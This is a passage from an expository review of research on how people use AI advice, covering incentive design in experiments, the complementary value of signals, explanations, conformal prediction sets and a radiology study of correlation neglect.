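Wu and colleagues also applied the test to a 2021 experiment by Kale, Kay and Hullman. In each of 32 rounds, participants managing a fantasy sports team decided whether to spend 1 million simulated dollars on a new player. Winning was worth 3.17 million. The team had a 50% chance of winning without the player, so hiring paid off only if it raised that chance above about 81.5%. Charts of predicted scores showed how much the player would help. The average chance of winning with the new player was 80.5%, so someone who never looked at the charts would do best never to hire.

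| | Expected score per round (millions) | Expected real pay for the session |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks at the charts | 1.57 | \$1.66 |
| Uses the charts perfectly | 1.77 | \$2.17 |
| Gain from the charts | 0.20 | \$0.51 |

Accounts started at 108 million, and participants received \$1 plus 8 cents for every million above 150 million at the end. The gain of 0.20 million per round adds up to 6.4 million over 32 rounds, worth 51 cents. Wu and colleagues consider this a reasonable incentive because it adds 31% to what a participant could earn without looking.

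Much of this is due to the 150-million cut-off. The first 42 million that participants earned brought them nothing, and even someone who never looked at the charts could expect to earn about 50 million. If the researchers had paid for every dollar earned and still paid a perfect participant \$2.17, they could have offered only about 2 cents per million, and using the charts would have been worth 13 cents.

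A drawback of a cut-off is that a participant who is far behind near the end has little to lose by gambling. Someone who never hires has about a 19% chance of winning 13 games or fewer, which leaves the account below 150 million and the pay at \$1.

A 2018 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues did worse on the test, although both it and the sports experiment had won awards for their design. Participants used predictions of a bus's arrival time to decide when to go to the stop. Under the three versions of the payoffs, perfect use of the predictions would have raised pay for the whole session by about 6, 28 and 4 cents, or between 2% and 7%.

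The test also makes the results look less impressive. Fernandes and colleagues reported that with their best display, about 80% of decisions would score above 90% of the optimum. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the display and always went to the stop at the same well-chosen time would average between 90% and 96% of the optimum, depending on the version.

The percentage of pay isn't an ideal measure of the incentive, however. If Kale and colleagues had raised the fixed payment from \$1 to \$3, the charts would have added only 14% to participants' pay, but looking at them would still have been worth 51 cents. A rational participant compares those 51 cents with the effort of using the charts. If using them takes an extra 10 seconds per round, the participant earns about \$5.70 an hour for that extra time.

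The same calculation works for AI advice if the baseline is the better of two strategies, always following the AI or always following one's own judgment. Suppose an experiment pays \$0.50 per correct answer over 20 trials, and careful participants can raise their accuracy from 80% to 85%. They gain one more correct answer, worth \$0.50. If being careful takes an extra 30 seconds per trial, they work ten more minutes for that \$0.50. Participants who accept every recommendation may do so because they understand how little the extra effort earns.

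The incentive was smaller still in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, which paid 2 cents per correct answer. A participant whose own answers were random guesses, but who knew exactly when to overrule the AI, would have earned less than 3 cents more than by always following it.

Some researchers doubt that performance pay affects participants much. Hullman and colleagues point out that even a rational agent would ignore the signal if using it added almost nothing to their pay, so in many designs it is unsurprising that money has little effect. Researchers who prefer flat pay can still run the test on the scores alone, to see whether good and bad use of the signal would produce sufficiently different scores.

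### When one error is worse than the other

Participants in a laboratory experiment don't face the consequences of missing a real disease, but the payoffs can penalize a missed disease three times as heavily as a false alarm. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) uses this ratio in one of its case studies. If correct decisions carry no penalty, participants should diagnose the disease once its probability exceeds one quarter. They should therefore accept an AI's prediction of disease more readily, and its prediction of no disease less readily, than if both errors were penalized equally.

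Counting errors can then be misleading, because an advisor can increase the number of errors and still help. If it causes four extra false alarms but prevents two missed diseases, the expert makes two more errors, but the total payoff rises by two. In the case study, one AI advisor led the expert to make 17.6% more errors, almost all of them false alarms. Another led to 41.4% more errors, including some missed diseases, and produced less value overall.

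Penalties make one kind of error more costly than the other only if the deductions for the two differ. One scheme in the *Incentive-Tuning* review paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. For a rational agent, this is the same as paying 7 cents per correct prediction with a lower starting amount, so the threshold stays at 50%. Real participants may react more strongly to a loss than to a missed gain, as prospect theory predicts, but they still have no reason to avoid one kind of error more than the other.

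The right ratio of payoffs is often unclear. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random selection of cases. In the cases where the judge saw no recommendation, the judge and the algorithm disagreed 284 times, and the algorithm was harsher in 195 of them. Used alone, the algorithm tended to require cash bail more often than the judge did for people who would not have offended. Whether the judge or the algorithm does better therefore depends on how bad needless bail is compared with releasing someone who goes on to offend.

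Ben-Michael and colleagues report the comparison for a range of cost ratios, so readers can apply their own. Reporting a range suits a field study in which nobody told the judge how much weight to give each error. But it can't show what the judge would have done under a different ratio, since a judge less concerned about needless bail might have required it more often. In an experiment, participants need to know one ratio before they choose, unless the researchers ask them for probabilities instead.

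Hullman and colleagues suggest another way to set the payoffs, in which researchers can first study how people in a real setting value the possible outcomes, then give those values to new participants as the scoring rule. Researchers shouldn't pay people for "correct" values in the first step, because they want to learn people's own valuations. *Incentive-Tuning* discusses a study of this kind, in which researchers asked people how harmful they found a hate-speech detector's errors and deliberately avoided rewarding particular answers.

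### Time and real stakes

Researchers can build time into a decision problem in the same way. In one version of the bus experiment, participants earned 8 coins for each minute they spent on other activities before going to the stop, lost 14 for each minute of waiting, and earned 14 for each minute at the destination. Participants who delayed going to the stop earned more from other activities but risked missing the bus.

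These payoffs cover imaginary minutes but not the participant's own time. Someone who could earn \$12 an hour on other tasks gives up 10 cents by spending another 30 seconds on a decision. If researchers judge that person only by accuracy, they are again using a different rule from the one the person faces, because the participant cares about the payoff minus those lost earnings.

To test whether people can use a signal well, researchers can fix the length of the session so that participants can't finish early by hurrying. To study how people trade time against accuracy, they can set a total time for a set of cases, so that spending longer on one case leaves less time for the others, much as it does for a radiologist with a full worklist.

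*Incentive-Tuning* recommends considering higher base pay for more complex tasks, so that poor performance on them is less likely to reflect low motivation. Higher base pay compensates participants for harder work and may keep them from dropping out. But participants receive it whether or not their answers are right, so it gives a rational participant no further reason to think about each case. A larger bonus for each correct answer would give them a reason, although paying people different amounts for the same time may seem unfair.

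The size of the stakes is harder to reproduce than their ratio. Multiplying all the flight payoffs by a thousand would leave the threshold at 36% for an agent who maximises expected payoff. An experiment with small payoffs can therefore test whether people use the right threshold, given what they know. However, larger stakes justify more effort to find out whether the flight will be delayed. A participant may be right to skip a two-minute check to save a few cents, but might make the same check without hesitation before a flight to a job interview.

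People outside the laboratory also care about things that a bonus doesn't capture. Hullman and colleagues mention getting to an important event in time and feeling like a good citizen after voting. Larger bonuses may narrow the gap, but experiments that vary the bonus have produced mixed results.

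## Did the person lack information or fail to use it?

A person who decides badly with an AI's help may have lacked the information to do better, or may have had it and not used it. Another test or a better AI could help in the first case, but in the second the person might overlook the new information too.

Guo and colleagues, in their 2025 framework, tell these cases apart by calculating how much a signal would add to the decisions someone already makes. Write $D$ for the person's decisions, $V$ for the signal, and $R$ for the rational agent's expected payoff when it sees whatever is in the brackets. The *complementary information value* of the signal is

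$$R(D \cup V) - R(D).$$

Any information a person uses should show up in how their decisions vary from case to case. The agent treats those decisions as a signal, so it doesn't have to copy them. If someone gets 90% of yes-or-no questions wrong, the agent gives the opposite answers and gets 90% right.

The cautious walker carries an umbrella after every "rain" forecast and half of the "dry" ones, for an expected payoff of −24.5. An agent that sees only whether the walker has an umbrella can do no better than copy them. If the agent also sees the forecast, its payoff rises to −14, so the forecast has a complementary value of 10.5, even though the walker already reads it every day. A perfect rain radar would add 24.5, ignoring the effort of checking it. The walker could have gained 10.5 of those points by using the forecast better, but lacked the information to gain the other 14.

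A large complementary value means that the person's decisions leave out useful information in the signal. A small value means either that the signal contains little information that matters for the decision or that the person's decisions already reflect it.

People can also score badly even when their answers preserve the information they had. Someone who always says "90%" when the true chance is 60% will score badly, but the agent can learn to read "90%" as 60%. Complementary value doesn't count this kind of error, which appears as a gap between the person's actual score and $R(D)$.

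### What a second opinion adds

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy and an AI with 80%. Yes and no are correct equally often, and the person's errors are independent of the AI's. The two disagree on 38 of every 100 questions, and the AI is right on 24 of these and the person on 14. Since nothing indicates which 14 those are, the agent does best by always following the AI. This gives 80% accuracy, which is 10 points better than the person alone but no better than the AI alone.

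Now suppose the AI also reports its confidence, and half its answers are 65% reliable and the other half 95%. The person is still right 70% of the time in each half. The agent should follow the person on the less reliable half and the AI on the other, and would be right 82.5% of the time overall.

| Correct answers per 100 | AI gives only its answer | AI also gives its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person's answers alone | 70 | 70 |
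| AI's output alone | 80 | 80 |
| Best use of both | 80 | 82.5 |
| What the AI adds to the person | 10 | 12.5 |
| What the person adds to the AI | 0 | 2.5 |

The person knows no more than before, but their opinion has become useful because the agent can now tell when to prefer it. For the same reason, testing signals one at a time can be misleading. Suppose the answer is "yes" when two coins match and "no" when they don't. Seeing one coin doesn't help you predict the answer unless you also see the other. Guo and colleagues address this by averaging what each signal adds to every combination of the others, which would give each coin half the credit.

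The framework also has a single-case version that measures how much a particular signal is worth on the cases where it appears. When the AI reports 95% confidence, switching from the person's answers to the AI's raises accuracy from 70% to 95%, so the signal is worth 25 percentage points. When it reports 65%, the agent keeps the person's answer and the signal is worth nothing. The two values average to the 12.5 points in the table.

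With real data, Guo and colleagues use two predictive models, one given both the signal and the person's decisions and one given only the decisions. The estimate is the average difference in payoff between the actions the agent would choose with each model.

The choice of model can change the result considerably. When Guo and colleagues estimated the value of a chest X-ray image on a scale from 0 to 1, they got 0.086 with linear regression, 0.108 with gradient boosting and 0.076 with a neural network. The neural network gave the lowest value even though its predictions scored best. This is puzzling because, under their scoring rule, the model with the best predictions should give the highest value.

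### Highlighting what people miss

Guo and colleagues used the single-case value to design a new kind of explanation. The popular method SHAP divides an AI's prediction among its input features, so a house's age might account for −\$7,500 of its predicted price. Their version, ILIV-SHAP, divides up the prediction's complementary value instead. It calculates what the AI would predict from only some of the features, how much that partial prediction would add to people's own guesses, and how the gain changes as each feature is added. A feature with a large effect on the predicted price can still get little credit if people's guesses already reflect it.

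The researchers tested the explanation on 421 people in the United States. Each person guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, then revised the guesses after seeing an AI's predictions. Participants saw six features of each house, but two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that participants could interpret. Both AIs were off by a little over 14% on average, but the best combination of people's own guesses and the AI's predictions could reduce the average error by 4.6 percentage points with the first AI, compared with 2.0 with the second.

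Some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw a SHAP explanation, and some saw the SHAP explanation with the most complementary features highlighted. The table shows how far the average percentage error fell after people saw the AI, with 95% intervals:

| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with more to add | 5.96 (5.50–6.42) | 5.88 (5.47–6.28) | 6.94 (6.50–7.38) |
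| AI with less to add | 6.33 (5.90–6.76) | 6.22 (5.71–6.72) | 5.31 (4.80–5.83) |

With the AI that had more to add, the highlights reduced the error by about one point more than either alternative. Guo and colleagues also conclude that this AI helped people more overall, but the evidence for that is weak. Across all three displays, the error fell by 6.24 points with this AI and 5.96 with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple tests). Without highlights, the AI with less to add did slightly better.

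The highlights also seem to have made the second AI less helpful, by about as much as they improved the first. Researchers who want to use the highlights would need to know why, since real users won't know in advance which of the two AIs they have.

The intervals are also probably too narrow. Their widths match a calculation that treats each participant's 12 answers as independent, although one person's answers are likely to resemble each other. Participants also had little to gain from using the AI well. Under the bonus formula, someone already making the best use of their own guesses would earn about 11 cents more by also making the best use of the first AI's predictions, or about 6 cents more with the second's, in a session that lasted over 20 minutes.

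Guo and colleagues also compared four tasks from an earlier experiment in which people gave their confidence before and after AI advice. They report that complementary value predicts how much the advice helped:

| Task | Complementary value of the AI | Actual fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

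The art task fits this claim, but the cities task had the lowest complementary value and more than twice the improvement of the census task. Four tasks are too few to show how closely complementary value and improvement are related. A high complementary value shows only that improvement is possible, and people may not achieve it.

### X-rays and deepfakes

Guo and colleagues applied the same measure to hospital records from Boston. The state was whether blood tests indicated a heart problem, and the signals were radiologists' reports on chest X-rays and the predictions of five AI models. Each model's predictions added at least 20% of the total available information value beyond what the reports contained. The reports also added information beyond each model's predictions.

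This doesn't show that the radiologists missed what the models found. A software tool had reduced each written report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so a detail that the radiologist described at length could count as unused. The radiologists were also describing an image, while the researchers had trained the models to predict the blood tests. Asking radiologists for their own probabilities, as in the experiment in the next section, avoids both problems.

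This also doesn't show that the radiologists knew something that wasn't in the image, because they may have noticed things in it that the models missed. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose testing for private knowledge by checking whether people's decisions add information to the AI's full inputs, instead of to its predictions. For images, however, researchers need a model to estimate how useful the full inputs are. If people's decisions add information, it may still have been in the image and been missed by that model too.

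In the deepfake data, people estimated the chance that a video was fake, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total available information value, and people's first answers contained about 15%. Their revised answers contained only about 30%, so people lost more than half of the information in the AI's predictions when they combined them with their own views.

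Overconfidence shared by all participants can't explain this loss, because the agent corrects for it. But the agent apparently doesn't know who gave each answer. If "70%" means different things to different people, some of the information will look lost even though each person used it consistently.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, looked at seven features of the same videos, such as blurriness and darkness. Of the seven, whether a face flickered added the most to people's unaided answers and the least to the AI's predictions. A feature can add little either because it is uninformative or because the predictions already reflect it. Flickering must be informative, since it added so much to people's answers, so the AI's predictions already reflect it.

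Seeing the AI's estimate reduced the value of this feature only slightly, which suggests that people still weren't using the feature much. Telling them to watch for flickering might work better than showing them a percentage.

### When people disagree about the payoffs

All these values depend on the payoffs. In the example of the 70% person and the 80% AI, the person added nothing because each correct answer earned one point. Suppose their accuracies stay the same, but acting now earns 1 point if the answer is "yes" and loses 3 if it is "no", while doing nothing earns 0. The agent should then act only if "yes" is more than 75% likely. When the AI says "yes", the chance is about 90% if the person agrees and 63% if they don't, so the agent should act only when both say "yes". This earns an expected 0.19 points per question, compared with 0.10 for following the AI alone, so the person's opinion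 is now valuable.

Doctors may weigh a missed disease differently for younger and older patients, so there may be no single right set of payoffs. Blackwell's ordering avoids having to choose a set, because it ranks one signal at least as high as another only if it is at least as good for every decision. Nobody can test every possible payoff rule, but for a state with two values, testing a family called V-shaped scoring rules is enough. Each has one threshold and depends only on which side of it the reported probability falls. For a rational agent, any other payoff rule is equivalent to a weighted mixture of these, so a signal that does at least as well as another at every threshold does at least as well under any payoffs.

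Many pairs of signals fail this test. For example, one AI's answers might always be 80% reliable, while another's are 55% reliable half the time and 99% reliable the other half. The first is more accurate on average, at 80% against 77%, and is better if acting requires 50% certainty. But if acting requires 90% certainty, the first AI's answers never justify it, while the second's do half the time.

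Guo and colleagues compared the five X-ray models at thresholds one percentage point apart, and VisionTransformer did best at every one. A hospital could therefore choose it without first deciding how bad a missed disease is. But its lead was slight, and every comparison used the same test images, so doing best at about a hundred thresholds is much weaker evidence than doing best on a hundred separate tests.

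Guo and colleagues also suggest calculating a signal's lowest value across all thresholds, as a worst case. Taken literally, that lowest value is always zero, because an agent with a threshold of 0% acts regardless of what it learns. The calculation would be more informative if researchers included only thresholds that somebody might defend.

### Why tell people what they could already work out?

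An explanation based on case details that the rational agent can already see doesn't change its decisions. Guo and colleagues point out that the same is true of the AI's prediction when the agent sees everything the AI saw and knows how it relates to the outcome. People use AI because they can't extract all the information in those details.

If one page of a ten-page file settles a yes-or-no question and the other nine are irrelevant, someone who has time to read only one page, picked at random, and otherwise has to guess will be right 55% of the time. If an explanation directs them to the deciding page, they will be right every time. The explanation doesn't reveal the answer, and an agent who had read the whole file would gain nothing from it. Directing someone to the right page can also make an AI's answer easier to check, as a later section explains.

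Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of people whom an explanation that highlights symptoms could help. One sees the details of a case imprecisely and finds the explanation easier to interpret. The other has accurate beliefs but chooses carelessly, and can use the explanation to judge whether the AI's diagnosis is safe to adopt. Both need some prior knowledge. Someone who has no idea how symptoms relate to diseases can't tell whether a highlighted symptom supports the diagnosis, so the explanation would have to state directly how likely the AI is to be right.

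Explanations can give even a rational agent new information if they draw on something the agent can't see. In one demonstration, Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. A judge, itself a language model standing in for a person, then had to work out which of the two had produced a piece of text. Three descriptions of what was active inside the model supplied nearly all the available information, but the judge made little use of it. Its accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three descriptions and 4 with five.

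Explanations can also help for reasons unrelated to their content. Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which some workers saw the AI's prediction with the words that most influenced it highlighted, and others saw it with random words highlighted. Compared with showing the prediction alone, highlighting the influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Random highlights can't help anyone judge a review, so much of the benefit may have come from people becoming more willing to follow an accurate AI.

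In another reanalysed experiment, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The explanations added almost no information to people's own judgments, and Guo and colleagues argue that their framework would have predicted the poor result. But the random highlights helped people even though they also contained no information. An explanation that said only "see page 7" would fail this test too, unless the researchers counted what the reader finds on that page. Measuring the information in an explanation can show what people learn from it directly, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the explanation will help them.

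### Lists of possible answers

Some AI systems give a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set, instead of a single one. Conformal prediction builds these lists so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Developers take, say, 99 labelled cases that the AI didn't see in training. They score each case as 1 minus the probability that the AI assigned to the right answer, so a high score means the AI did badly. If the 90th lowest score is 0.85, the AI will list every answer it considers at least 15% likely. A new case of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 99, so it has a 90% chance of scoring no worse than the 90th.

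The 90% is an average over cases. The lists could contain the right answer 95% of the time for the easiest four fifths of patients and only 70% of the time for the rest. A doctor who applies the 90% to an individual patient may be badly wrong.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, show that these lists, like explanations, add nothing for an agent who knows how the case details relate to the outcome. An agent who sees only the list can learn from it, but has to know how often each list occurs with each correct answer. Suppose diseases A, B and C have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the list contains only B and C. A 95% coverage rate and the priors don't determine whether B or C is more likely. Giving A the remaining 5% and dividing the rest in proportion to the priors makes B twice as likely as C, but if the AI produces this list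 mainly when C is the right answer, the agent would choose C.

People use the lists in other ways. In an earlier experiment on labelling images, some participants chose an answer and then checked whether it was on the list, while others considered only the listed answers. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two imaginary users, an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is on the list and a guesser who picks from the list at random. An invented example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose developers can choose between lists of five answers that contain the right one 95% of the time and lists of two that contain it 80% of the time. The two users would then be right this often:

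| | Expert | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers, 95% coverage | 95% | 19% |
| Two answers, 80% coverage | 80% | 40% |

The expert does better with the longer list and the guesser with the shorter one, so developers can't choose the best coverage rate without knowing who will use the list.

A third strategy is to choose the action whose worst result, across the listed answers, is least bad. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this is the best policy for a particular kind of cautious decision-maker who knows only the list and its coverage rate. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) addresses the related problem of minimising expected loss in the worst situation that the coverage rate allows, and derives the best decision rule and the best lists to use with it. A doctor who mainly wants to rule out dangerous conditions might reasonably use this strategy, but someone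 making many small decisions would usually do better to maximise the average payoff.

Lists can also save effort. Someone sorting images into 1,000 categories can't consider them all, and may rationally stop after a few. A list of five lets them focus on comparing the most likely categories. The measured benefits have been small so far. In the image-labelling experiment, the lists helped most with images unlike those the AI was trained on. Even there, people were only about 4 percentage points more accurate than when they saw the AI's top few answers with its stated probabilities.

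## How well do experts combine AI advice with their own judgment?

Many of the experiments described so far tested laypeople, who may have had little to add to an AI's advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists. They asked for the radiologists' probabilities with and without an AI's help, so they could estimate how a rational agent would have combined the radiologist's opinion with the AI's. The paper first appeared in 2023, and its AI is CheXpert, a 2019 research model that estimates from a chest X-ray how likely various abnormalities are.

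### The radiology experiment

The cases came from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital. Radiologists always saw the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, and whether they saw the patient's history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. The AI had no access to the history.

Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so each one worked under all four combinations. In the largest version of the experiment, 159 radiologists read a different set of 15 patients under each combination. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier one. In the third version, the other 35 radiologists read 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it. The last two versions show how the AI changed a radiologist's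 opinion of a particular patient.

Radiologists used a slider to give the probability that each abnormality was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some could also win \$120, and their chance of winning was higher if their probabilities had a lower squared error. The bonus made no clear difference to their accuracy.

Many of these abnormalities have no definitive test, and when a test does exist, doctors usually order it only if they already suspect something. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had five experienced chest specialists read every case with the history, and counted an abnormality as present if the average of the specialists' probabilities was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with that panel. By this standard, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling cases with an abnormality from cases without one.

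The main results cover two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs ("airspace opacity") and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The table gives average effects, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

| | X-ray only | Effect of adding the AI | Effect of adding the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's probability (points) | 21.2 | −4.0 (−4.6 to −3.4) | −0.1 (−0.5 to 0.3) |
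| Distance from the panel's verdict (points) | 22.6 | +0.3 (−0.5 to 1.1) | −0.9 (−1.7 to −0.1) |
| Seconds per patient | 154 | +5.9 (1.3 to 10.5) | +8.1 (3.2 to 13.1) |

The radiologists moved their probabilities towards the AI's but didn't become more accurate on average. The history made them slightly more accurate.

The result for the AI holds up fairly well when Agarwal and colleagues change how they define or score accuracy. Across six alternatives, the AI's effect ranges from a 0.6-point improvement to a 1.9-point deterioration. The benefit of the history is less robust. It is no longer clear when the researchers exclude cases on which the panel was unsure, or when they first correct the radiologists' probabilities for systematic errors, and it disappears when the standard comes from other participants who saw only the X-ray. The panel had read the history, so some of the benefit may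 come from the panel and the radiologists responding to the same notes.

### When the AI was unsure

The average combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when its predicted probability of an abnormality was close to zero, and worse when that probability was in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists can't have been rational agents with correct beliefs, because such an agent never expects to do worse after seeing more information.

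Their measure of accuracy makes this harder to judge. They based the bonus on squared error but report the plain distance between each probability and the panel's verdict, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 10%, the AI's estimate is 40%, and the true chance is 30%. If the radiologist moves to 25%, they get closer to the truth and their expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.21. But their expected distance from the verdict rises from 34 points to 40, because plain distance rewards exaggeration, as it did with the flight delays.

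Some of the apparent harm from uncertain predictions could therefore come from sensible updating. Updating probably doesn't explain all of it, because recommendations for treatment or follow-up also agreed with the panel less often in the same range. Scoring the probabilities by squared error would be a cleaner test.

### Estimating what a rational radiologist would say

Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. To update on the AI's prediction, a rational radiologist multiplies their own odds by the strength of the AI's evidence, which is how many times more likely that prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent, among cases that look the same to the radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues let real radiologists depart from this rule by adding two weights:

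$$\text{final odds} = (\text{own odds})^{d} \times (\text{strength of AI evidence})^{b}.$$

A rational agent has $b = d = 1$. If $b$ is smaller than $d$, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to their own reading.

The radiologist's unaided probability gives the "own odds", and their probability with the AI's help gives the "final odds". To estimate the strength of the AI's evidence, the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones. They tested the model only on patients it hadn't seen in training, which avoids the leak that a random split could cause in the law-school admission data.

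The radiologists' answers fitted a model in which they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading much better than one in which they allowed for both being based on the same X-ray. Treating the two as independent is an error called correlation neglect. The better-fitting model had a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's own.

To see the effect of the second error, suppose an abnormality has a 50% probability before anyone looks at the X-ray, and the radiologist and the AI each put it at 80%. If their evidence is independent, their 4-to-1 odds multiply to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both estimates come from the same shadow, interpreted in the same way, the AI's prediction adds no information and the probability is still 80%.

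| | Correct answer | Assumes independence, full weight on the AI | Assumes independence, quarter weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | 94% | 94% | 85% |
| Same evidence | 80% | 94% | 85% |

The quarter weight makes the radiologist too cautious in the first case but undoes most of the double counting in the second.

An expert who ignores the overlap can also adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have an abnormality, and for one image the radiologist's estimate is 60% and the AI's is 30%. On its own, the AI's estimate is evidence for the abnormality, because it is twice the usual rate. But if the AI usually gives 70% for images that the radiologist puts at 60%, then 30% is surprisingly low, and the radiologist should probably lower their estimate. A radiologist who treats the AI as independent would raise it, to 78% if they give the AI's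 evidence full weight or 65% if they give it a quarter of that weight.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make decisions worse. The radiologist moves in the right direction but not far enough, so a rational agent would also have changed any decision the radiologist changes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also need the second error to explain why the AI did harm in some cases.

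They sorted the readings by what ignoring the overlap would do and compared the radiologists with their estimate of a rational agent:

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Actual change in distance from the verdict | Change for a rational agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no overshooting | 25% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Right direction, may go too far | 52% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points |
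| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

Weighted by their shares, the actual changes add up to almost zero, while the rational agent's changes reduce the original distance by about 7.7 points, or a third.

However, up to half of that reduction may have little to do with the AI. On average, radiologists gave the abnormalities a 23% probability, but the panel found them in only 15% of cases. Correcting the radiologists' unaided probabilities for such errors brings them about 4 points closer to the panel's verdict, without any AI prediction. The rational agent makes the same correction, so its advantage includes this gain.

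When Agarwal and colleagues use corrected probabilities for the radiologists' own readings, the weights radiologists place on the AI and on their own readings become 0.60 and 0.64. Correlation neglect still fits the data best, but there is now little sign that radiologists favoured their own readings over the AI's.

The radiologists may also have lacked the information to do better. The researchers told them how accurate the AI was for each abnormality and that it used only the X-ray, and showed them 50 examples of its predictions. But the instructions include no mention of the panel's verdicts on those examples, and without them the radiologists could not have learned how often the AI was right when it disagreed with them. By Hullman and colleagues' criterion, this makes it hard to attribute the shortfall to bad reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists updated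 badly or updated correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI behaves.

### When does useful advice become harmful?

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models the same error mathematically. It defines what the AI adds, called its complementary information value, as the value of the person's and the AI's information together minus the value of the person's information alone.

The joint value can be much larger than the separate values suggest, as in the example of the two coins. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If their errors are independent, flags from both raise it to 83%.

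A person gets this benefit only if they combine the sources correctly. For squared error and some similar losses, the paper proves that

$$\text{actual gain} = \text{value the AI adds} - \text{loss from misusing it}.$$

If the second term is larger, the person would do better without the AI.

The model represents knowledge as many equally informative pieces of evidence about an unknown number. The person and the AI each average the pieces they have. The *overlap*, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each average is but treats the two as independent, and so counts the shared pieces twice.

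Suppose the person's expected squared error is 1 with no evidence and 0.5 with the nine pieces they have. Two thirds of the AI's pieces are among those nine. Expected errors are then:

| Pieces the AI has | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring overlap | The same, quarter weight on the AI | Best use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.489 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.473 | 0.455 |
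| 12 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.460 | 0.464 | 0.423 |

With three pieces, the AI could reduce the person's error by 0.011, but double counting adds 0.021, so the advice increases the error overall. With nine, the assisted person does better than either the person or the AI alone. With twelve, the AI alone does better than the assisted person.

In general, advice helps someone who ignores the overlap if at most half of the AI's evidence is already theirs. Above that, it helps only if

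$$\tau_A > (2\lambda - 1)(\tau_0 + \tau_H),$$

where $\tau_A$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_0$ measure how informative the AI's evidence, the person's evidence and their prior knowledge are. In the example, the AI needs more than six pieces. If the overlap were above 75%, no AI would be strong enough to help without also being good enough to replace the person.

The paper concludes that as AI improves, automation will eventually outperform people using AI advice, unless people get better at using it. But even with the twelve-piece AI, the person's judgment still adds useful information, since combining the two optimally gives the lowest error. The paper therefore recommends teaching people to account for the overlap between the AI's advice and their own judgment, and training AI systems to predict what people miss.

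These results assume that people give the AI full weight. The fifth column, an added calculation, shows what happens when they give it less. At a quarter of the weight, the three-piece AI becomes helpful, and advice can do harm on average only if the overlap is above seven eighths. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, similarly finds that too little trust can compensate for correlation neglect in yes-or-no decisions. Persuading people to trust an accurate AI more could therefore make them less accurate if they continue to ignore the overlap.

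### Should the radiologist or the AI decide?

Agarwal and colleagues use their results to design a policy that assigns each case, based on the AI's prediction, to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. They assume that a radiologist costs \$10 per case and the AI costs nothing. They estimate from the radiologists' recommendations that the typical radiologist considers a missed abnormality twice as bad as a false alarm.

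For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed abnormality costs less than \$100. If it costs much more, radiologists should handle about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The policy with the fewest costly errors would also save \$4.90 of the \$10.

If radiologists were rational, there would be no reason to hide the AI's prediction from them. Even if a missed abnormality cost \$10,000, the AI would handle 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist who saw its prediction would make the same decision. Radiologists would decide the other cases after seeing the AI's prediction. The advice to hide the prediction therefore depends on radiologists continuing to make the errors seen in the experiment.

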